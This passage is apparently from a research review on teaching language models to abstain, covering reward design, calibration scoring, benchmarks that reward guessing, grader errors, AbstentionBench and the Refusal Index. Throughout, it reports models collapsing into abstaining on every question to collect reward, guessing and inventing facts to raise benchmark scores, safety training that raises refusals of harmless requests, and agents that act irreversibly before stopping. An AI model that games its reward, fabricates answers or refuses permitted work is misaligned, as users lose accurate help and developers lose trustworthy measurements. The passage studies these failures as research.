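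Other researchers have run into the same obstacle. *RULE* (2025) trained models to refuse questions about material a developer wants them to forget, which is a different goal from admitting ignorance. Models trained with reinforcement learning from the start refused too rarely, while those first steered toward refusing did better. *Abstain-R1* (2026) starts by fine-tuning on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

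A training program can also insert abstentions into the model's attempts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mem-π*, trained a model that writes hints for a separate AI agent, or abstains when a hint wouldn't help. Each group of attempts includes exactly one without a hint, and training compares its result with the average result of the attempts with hints. This works well because the agent carries on with its task either way, so the program can measure what abstaining is worth. When a chatbot abstains on a birthday question, the program has no later result to measure, so the developer has to choose what abstaining is worth.

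### Abstaining as an easy reward

If the reward for abstaining is too high, a model can earn it on every question without knowing anything. Jha and colleagues varied this reward on the medical questions, while giving a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If abstaining earns $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+r)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B abstained | Granite 2B right | Qwen3 4B abstained | Qwen3 4B right |
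|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7.0% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41.0% | 48.0% |

The first row matches the threshold rule. A blind guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so abstaining has no advantage. In the last row, Granite abstains on every question, which is also a sensible response to the reward. Before training, it answered 47 percent of the questions correctly, so answering everything would earn about −0.06 per question, while abstaining on everything earns 0.3. Even the more selective behavior it learned with a reward of 0 would have earned only about 0.32. The stronger Qwen model had more to gain from answering.

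A collapse like this can be hard to reverse because the training program can't reward answers that the model never gives. Abstention is hard to start for the same reason.

In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), agents that search for information before answering refused 99.9 percent of the time when they began reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning and received a reward of only 0.05 for refusing. An untrained agent rarely finds the right answer, so a small, certain reward for refusing can easily exceed the average reward for trying. Agents that were only fine-tuned refused about 10 to 13 percent of the time. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, raising the reward for refusing made the remaining answers more reliable but eliminated many correct ones.

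Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, train a system in which one part searches and another either answers from the evidence or abstains. They explain why rewards are easier to earn by abstaining in such a system. When the evidence is insufficient, the answering part only has to abstain, but when it is sufficient, that part must both decide to answer and get the answer right. They therefore add irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence, so that the model also practices answering when the evidence looks messy. The trained system answered 42.3 percent of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3 percent for the best alternative. They turned abstention off for these tests, so the results show that the system learned to answer, but not how well it would abstain.

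The right reward for abstaining depends partly on how good the model already is, because a reward that makes a strong model slightly more careful can make a weak one stop answering.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can avoid fixing a threshold during training by having the model state how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

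$$c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating a confidence of $q = p$. Suppose a model has narrowed a birthday down to two dates with chances of 60 and 40 percent. Naming the first date with 60 percent confidence earns 0.36 on average. Naming it with complete certainty earns 0.20, and naming the second date with 40 percent confidence earns 0.16. The model does best by giving its best answer and stating its confidence accurately.

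The form of the penalty matters because a logarithmic penalty, like the one in pretraining, could make it better for the model to answer wrongly on purpose. The 60 percent date would earn at most about −0.07 on average, while an answer sure to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with only one and a third with neither. Rewarding accurate confidence left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1 percent compared with 63.0 percent for the usual reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. A model that was right 63 percent of the time and always claimed to be certain would have a gap of 0.37. On math problems, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

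This model still answers every question, but someone could turn its confidence into abstention by hiding answers below a threshold. If an error is three times as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold should be 75 percent, and it could be changed later without retraining the model. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that a threshold will separate right answers from wrong ones. On the same questions, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only about 69 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave only wrong answers would be perfectly calibrated if it stated zero confidence in each.

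### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

Developers also compare finished models on public benchmarks, and most benchmarks set $L$ to 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" would score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some made-up facts would score 5 or 6. Developers who pick the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

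Two OpenAI models illustrate this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and didn't answer the rest. So o4-mini scored higher on accuracy despite making almost four times as many errors. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed much more and got 21.8 percent right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2 percent.

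Their proposal is an "open rubric", which means including the scoring rule in the question. To test it, they applied a simple way of reducing hallucinations to four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows average scores without and then with this check:

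| Model | $L=0$, rule not stated | $L=1$, rule not stated | $L=0$, rule stated | $L=1$, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer focused on accuracy would reject it. But when the rule was stated, the check raised every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

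When the model was told that errors carried no penalty ($L=0$), the check never led it to abstain. Instead, the model picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy and would probably help without a stated rule too. At $L=1$, the check also helped when the rule was not stated. Stating the rule lets a model behave differently under different penalties, so it can guess on an exam without guessing everywhere. Telling GPT-5 about a penalty of 1, without the check, raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18.

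The claim that benchmarks keep models guessing is harder to establish than the arithmetic behind it. The experiment compares scores but doesn't train or select models under different rules. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions lowered its accuracy, which makes it something of a counterexample. The training experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues are better evidence that incentives matter, but they concern the training reward, which a developer can change without waiting for leaderboards to change.

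Better incentives may also not be enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They were told the penalty and still answered too often, which suggests they overestimated their chances of being right or didn't adjust their answers to the penalty. A new scoring rule can make either problem visible without fixing it.

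Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule and keep guessing when it doesn't. Evaluations that penalized errors differently for each question, without stating the rule, would be closer to ordinary use, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is.

### What graders can't label reliably

All these methods depend on a grader, whose errors can change how often a model abstains. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple set of rules, the model abstained on about 96 percent of questions and got none right. This was probably because the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering almost never earned a reward. Overly lenient graders have the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders sometimes accept long, wrong answers,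 which rewards bluffing.

It can also be hard to judge whether a question has an answer. Shi and colleagues had experts check a sample of the math problems that a model had rewritten to be unanswerable, and they judged only 87 percent to be unanswerable. If the rest of the training set was similar, the reward sometimes favored abstaining on problems that had a solution. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

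Park and colleagues used a label that is easier to produce. Their program counts evidence as sufficient if a retrieved document contains the correct answer. By that test, a document about an April 1 concert would count as sufficient evidence for the question about Mia Holdner's birthday.

A grader can't tell from a single correct answer whether the model knew it or guessed. This hardly matters over many questions about birthdays, because lucky guesses are rare. On a question with two options, however, a blind guess is right half the time. If a correct answer scores 1, an error −1 and abstaining 0, guessing blindly scores 0 on average, the same as abstaining, so the model has no reason to prefer "I don't know" unless the penalty for errors is larger.

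Graders also need to know the right answer. Developers can build training questions from recorded facts, but Jago Pere's birthday isn't one of them. The questions that most call for abstention are therefore the least likely to appear in the training set, so the model has to learn to abstain on them by generalizing from questions about recorded facts it doesn't know.

Even with a perfect answer key, someone has to set the penalty $L$. A wrong dose of prednisone for a dog is far worse than a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for, so one value of $L$ can't suit both. Hedged answers are also hard to score. "Sometime in autumn" is a true and fairly informative answer to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday, but a grader with scores only for right, wrong and "I don't know" has no suitable score for it.

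## Does learned abstention carry over to new kinds of questions?

Besides asking about recorded facts, users ask questions that rest on a false assumption or leave out information the answer depends on. A training set may contain no questions like these, so a model's behavior on them depends on what it learned to look for in the questions it was trained on.

### Five reasons to abstain

The table gives one example for each of five reasons. The invented novel comes from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. The question about the actress Anna Karina comes from *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o named a husband although Karina was divorced by then.

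| Reason | Example | What a model might learn to notice | Where that wouldn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten or unseen fact | When is Mia Holdner's birthday? | A weak memory of the answer | The dog's dose, because the model may remember all the pharmacology |
| Invented entity | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | An unfamiliar name | Karina's husband, because Karina is famous |
| False premise | Who was Anna Karina's husband from 1966 to 1967? | A conflict with a known fact | Jago Pere's birthday, because the model knows nothing that could conflict |
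| Missing context | How much prednisone should my dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? | A missing quantity | The World Cup, because no detail from the user would settle it |
| Unknowable future | Who will win the World Cup in 2050? | A date in the future | Mia Holdner's birthday, because it is in the past |

Kazei's small Qwen model, which abstained only on questions about recent events, seems to have learned a clue much like the last one.

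Different reasons for abstaining also call for different replies. A model should ask for the dog's weight, point out that Karina was divorced, and admit that it doesn't know Mia Holdner's birthday. A model that has learned a single phrase for all three cases will sometimes abstain when it should and still mislead the user.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests that a model that fails to abstain has often answered a different question. If it assumes that the dog weighs 10 kilograms, it will say 50 mg, which is correct for a dog of that weight but may be wrong for the user's dog. This explanation fits missing context and false premises well, but it fits Jago Pere's birthday less well, because a model can understand that question perfectly and still make up a date.

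### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted the datasets into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, events too recent for the model's training data, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. They made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems, which leaves questions like "How many apples does she have left?" None of the six scenarios covers a documented fact that the model has forgotten, such as Mia Holdner's birthday.

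The evaluation covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several checkpoints saved partway through training. The main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstained when a question called for it. A small Llama model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88 percent of the time.

Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. No model was best on every dataset, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. More accurate models tended to abstain better on math problems with missing context but worse on questions about recent events. If abstention were a single skill, the results should have been more consistent.

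Across the Tülu 3 checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning and then training on human preferences raised abstention recall in most scenarios compared with the base model. But recall on prompts with missing context fell, with a sharp drop during fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such prompts. The last stage, reinforcement learning on math and on instructions that a program can check, lowered recall.

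Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average, and they abstained less even on math and science, where reasoning training should help most. When a problem was missing background information, they often made some up. Letting s1.1 think longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention didn't improve on one set of math problems and got worse on another. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

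The 24 percent figure comes from only two pairs of models, and reasoning itself may not be the cause. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting older models to think step by step could improve abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is rewards that favor definite answers.

A system prompt (instructions that a model reads before the user's question) describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without making them abstain wrongly much more often. But because the prompt lists the situations to watch for, the improvement doesn't show that a model would recognize a reason to abstain that nobody had mentioned.

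All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the models people use at the end of 2026.

### How different were the test questions?

A claim that abstention transfers means little unless we know how the test differed from the training. In some studies the difference is small. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems with a reward for abstaining that fell between the rewards for right and wrong answers. On AIME, an American math competition, the model trained with their most cautious setting answered 8.9 percent of problems wrongly, compared with 79.1 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

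In this case, the training and test problems covered the same subject, and in both the reason to abstain was that the problem was too hard for the model. Before abstaining, the model wrote that it lacked a technique or wasn't confident of solving the problem. That self-assessment wouldn't help with the prednisone question, where the multiplication is easy but the weight is missing. Similarly, when Shi and colleagues trained models on faulty competition problems and tested them on faulty word problems, the models still had to notice the same kind of fault.

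Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier that reads a model's internal activity to decide whether the model should answer or abstain. They trained it on questions with no definite answer (KUQ), passages that leave out the answer (SQuAD 2.0), and questions that require combining several documents, one of which is missing (MuSiQue). They then tested it, without further training, on HotpotQA and SelfAware. It made better decisions than the model's own leaning toward answering or abstaining for all 12 models on both datasets. The average improvement was 6.9 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for ten of the models on the original datasets.

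The reasons for abstaining on the new datasets were mostly the same as on the earlier ones. HotpotQA, like MuSiQue, asks questions that combine several documents, and SelfAware, like KUQ, contains questions with no definite answer. The classifier is also separate from the language model. Its success shows that the internal signal is partly shared across datasets, but a model fine-tuned on the first three might not abstain any better on the other two.

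Models trained to abstain can also do so much more reliably on some kinds of questions than on others. *TIAR* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that had the best balance of recall and precision in five of six *AbstentionBench* categories, but its recall ranged across categories from about 47 to 100 percent. In the weakest category, several of the comparison methods also scored between 45 and 47 percent, so choosing among them made almost no difference there.

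A full answer would require training a separate model on each of the five reasons for abstaining and testing it on the other four. Existing results cover only a few of these 20 combinations.

### Abstaining often, but on the wrong questions

A model's abstention rate doesn't show whether it abstains on the right questions. Suppose two models each abstain on 40 of 100 questions, and a tester then makes them answer those 40 as well. Each model gets 50 of the 100 right.

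| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 40 | 30 |
| Answered wrongly | 20 | 30 |
| Abstained, would have been wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Abstained, would have been right | 10 | 20 |
| Refusal Index | 0.59 | 0 |

Model B's abstentions are no better than random, because it would answer half of all the questions correctly and also half of the ones it abstains on. Model A abstains mostly on questions it would have got wrong, so it makes ten fewer errors than Model B and gives ten more right answers.

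The Refusal Index in the last row comes from *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It is the rank correlation between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to get that question wrong. A model scores 1 if it is always more likely to decline harder questions, and 0 if there is no relationship.

Pan and colleagues can't observe these probabilities directly, so they run the test twice. In the first pass the model may decline, and in the second it has to answer the questions it declined. They assume that declining and being wrong each happen when a hidden, normally distributed score crosses a threshold. They then find the correlation $\rho$ between the two scores that best fits the four counts, and convert it to a rank correlation:

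$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

For model A, $\rho$ is about 0.61, which gives an index of 0.59.

The study tested 16 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It tested five of them with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. Across the prompts, the refusal rate typically varied by 39 percent of its average, but the index varied by only 9 percent. A cautious prompt therefore makes a model abstain more often without making it much better at choosing when. Gemma 3 12B was a partial exception, as its index varied by 23 percent.

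Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index between models, and size explained little. The developer mattered more. Claude models and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy predicted, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that training data and methods affect abstention more than size does, although they didn't vary the training themselves.

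The index also depends on the kind of question. These are the results for five open models:

| Kind of question | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Document with false claims | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Contradictory documents | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Document without the answer | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

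Of the five models, Llama 3.1 70B handled false claims best and contradictory documents worst, and Mistral Large did the reverse. A good score on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another. The last two rows aren't strictly comparable with the first two, because the questions in the last two have no right answer and Pan and colleagues had to mix them half and half with factual questions answered from memory.

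For the same reason, the index isn't ideal for ranking models. Its rankings across eight tests had an agreement score of only 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.87 for rankings by the share of right answers. Pan and colleagues call the index's rankings stable because they had the highest agreement, 0.49, after the effects of accuracy and refusal rate were statistically removed.

Other tests score a wrong guess lower than an abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) does this in its index, which it distinguishes from the hallucination rate, or how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. If every question a model doesn't answer correctly counts as one it doesn't know, the rate is 33 percent for model A (20 out of 60) and 43 percent for model B (30 out of 70). A model that never answered would have a rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

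### Does safety training help?

Safety training shows a model many examples of declining, and it can make the model decline too often. In *SafeKey* (2025), every safety fine-tuning method increased refusals of borderline but harmless requests. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports a similar effect for questions about culture. Base models rarely refused, but most models with later training refused sensitive questions more often than less sensitive ones.

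In that study, the answers that models still gave didn't become less accurate with training, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models withhold what they know. But their accuracy doesn't show whether the models could have answered the questions they refused. Neither study measured whether safety training makes a model better at abstaining when it lacks the answer.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* comes closer. It describes training three chat models on both abstention and safety refusals, in either order. When safety came first, the models refused harmful requests but lost much of their general ability and stopped giving many of their right answers. They learned both kinds of refusal without this loss when abstention came first. The difference may be partly due to the safety examples, which came from FalseReject, a dataset also meant to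 reduce unnecessary refusals. Ending with it may have kept the models willing to answer.

The same researchers looked for a shared mechanism using 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include requests for the phone numbers of a nonexistent person and a real private person, plus an answerable version of each. For each kind of declining, they measured the average difference in internal activity between the prompts that models declined and their answerable versions. The two average differences had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

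A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from harmless ones was also right 80 to 86 percent of the time about which prompts called for abstention. A probe trained on the abstention prompts was right only 58 to 63 percent of the time about which requests were unsafe, where chance is 50 percent. Many of the abstention prompts involved things that don't exist, so the second probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help with a request about a real person.

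*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* found a similarity of only 0.19 in Qwen3-4B, though this is well above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random patterns of that size. Differences in the prompts may explain much of the gap between the studies. The first study used the same topics and wording for both kinds of refusal and kept only prompts that every model declined, while the second combined trivia questions about invented things with harmful instructions from another dataset.

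Even this smaller overlap affected what the model wrote. When asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't recall anyone by that name. After the researchers subtracted the safety pattern from its internal activity, it answered "Emily Lacey", an actress who doesn't exist. So weakening a model's safety refusals in this way may also make it more likely to invent facts.

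Models refuse different kinds of requests through partly different mechanisms. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) removed a safety pattern from chat models. Safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in other categories, such as incomplete requests or ones beyond the model's abilities. Adding any one of 11 refusal patterns made the models decline more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of pattern mostly changed the wording of the refusal.

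Trying to make a model more truthful can weaken its safety refusals. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B toward factual accuracy. Gentle steering raised its accuracy on a truthfulness test from 14.4 to 15.6 percent and the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8 to 2.2 percent. The strongest steering raised accuracy to 26.1 percent and the success rate of harmful requests to 74.8 percent. They steered the model toward correct answers rather than abstention, so this result concerns abstention only indirectly.

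The evidence suggests that safety training can make a model more likely to decline in general, but it gives little reason to expect the model to get better at choosing which factual questions to decline. Measuring the Refusal Index before and after training on safety refusals alone would test this directly.

### Agents and impossible tasks

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. It may have to stop because a tool has failed or its instructions conflict, and sometimes the problem becomes apparent only partway through the task.

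*AgentAbstain* (2026), from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, tests eight such scenarios using pairs of similar tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and stop on the other, and it gets credit only if it does both. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. An agent that decides by coin flip and completes every task it attempts scores 25 percent on average.

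The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. Some of the failures may have occurred because the agent failed the task it should have completed. These results are from July 2026, over a year after the *AbstentionBench* models came out, but they don't show whether abstention has improved because they come from a different kind of test.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks they lacked the capabilities to finish and measured how often they carried on anyway. Carrying on was a major problem for current agents, and open Qwen models were especially likely to do it. The study suggests that long chains of tool calls make it harder for agents to recognize that a task is impossible. For instance, an agent asked to book a trip may search for flights and compare prices before it finds that it has no way to pay.

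Adding unanswerable questions to an agent's training can make it refuse more often, but it can also reduce the share of questions it answers correctly. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, search agents trained by reinforcement learning without such questions refused 0.5 percent of the time and answered 47.2 percent of questions correctly. When unanswerable questions made up a tenth of the training set, refusals rose to 6.0 percent and correct answers to 48.3 percent. When they made up a fifth, refusals rose to 29.3 percent and correct answers fell to 42.5 percent.

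Timing matters more for agents than for chatbots. *AgentAbstain* found that some agents recognized a reason to stop only after they had done something irreversible. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alex, and the address book lists two people by that name. If the agent sends the contract to one of them and then asks which Alex the user meant, it has noticed the ambiguity too late. A test that checked only its final message would still count this as abstention.
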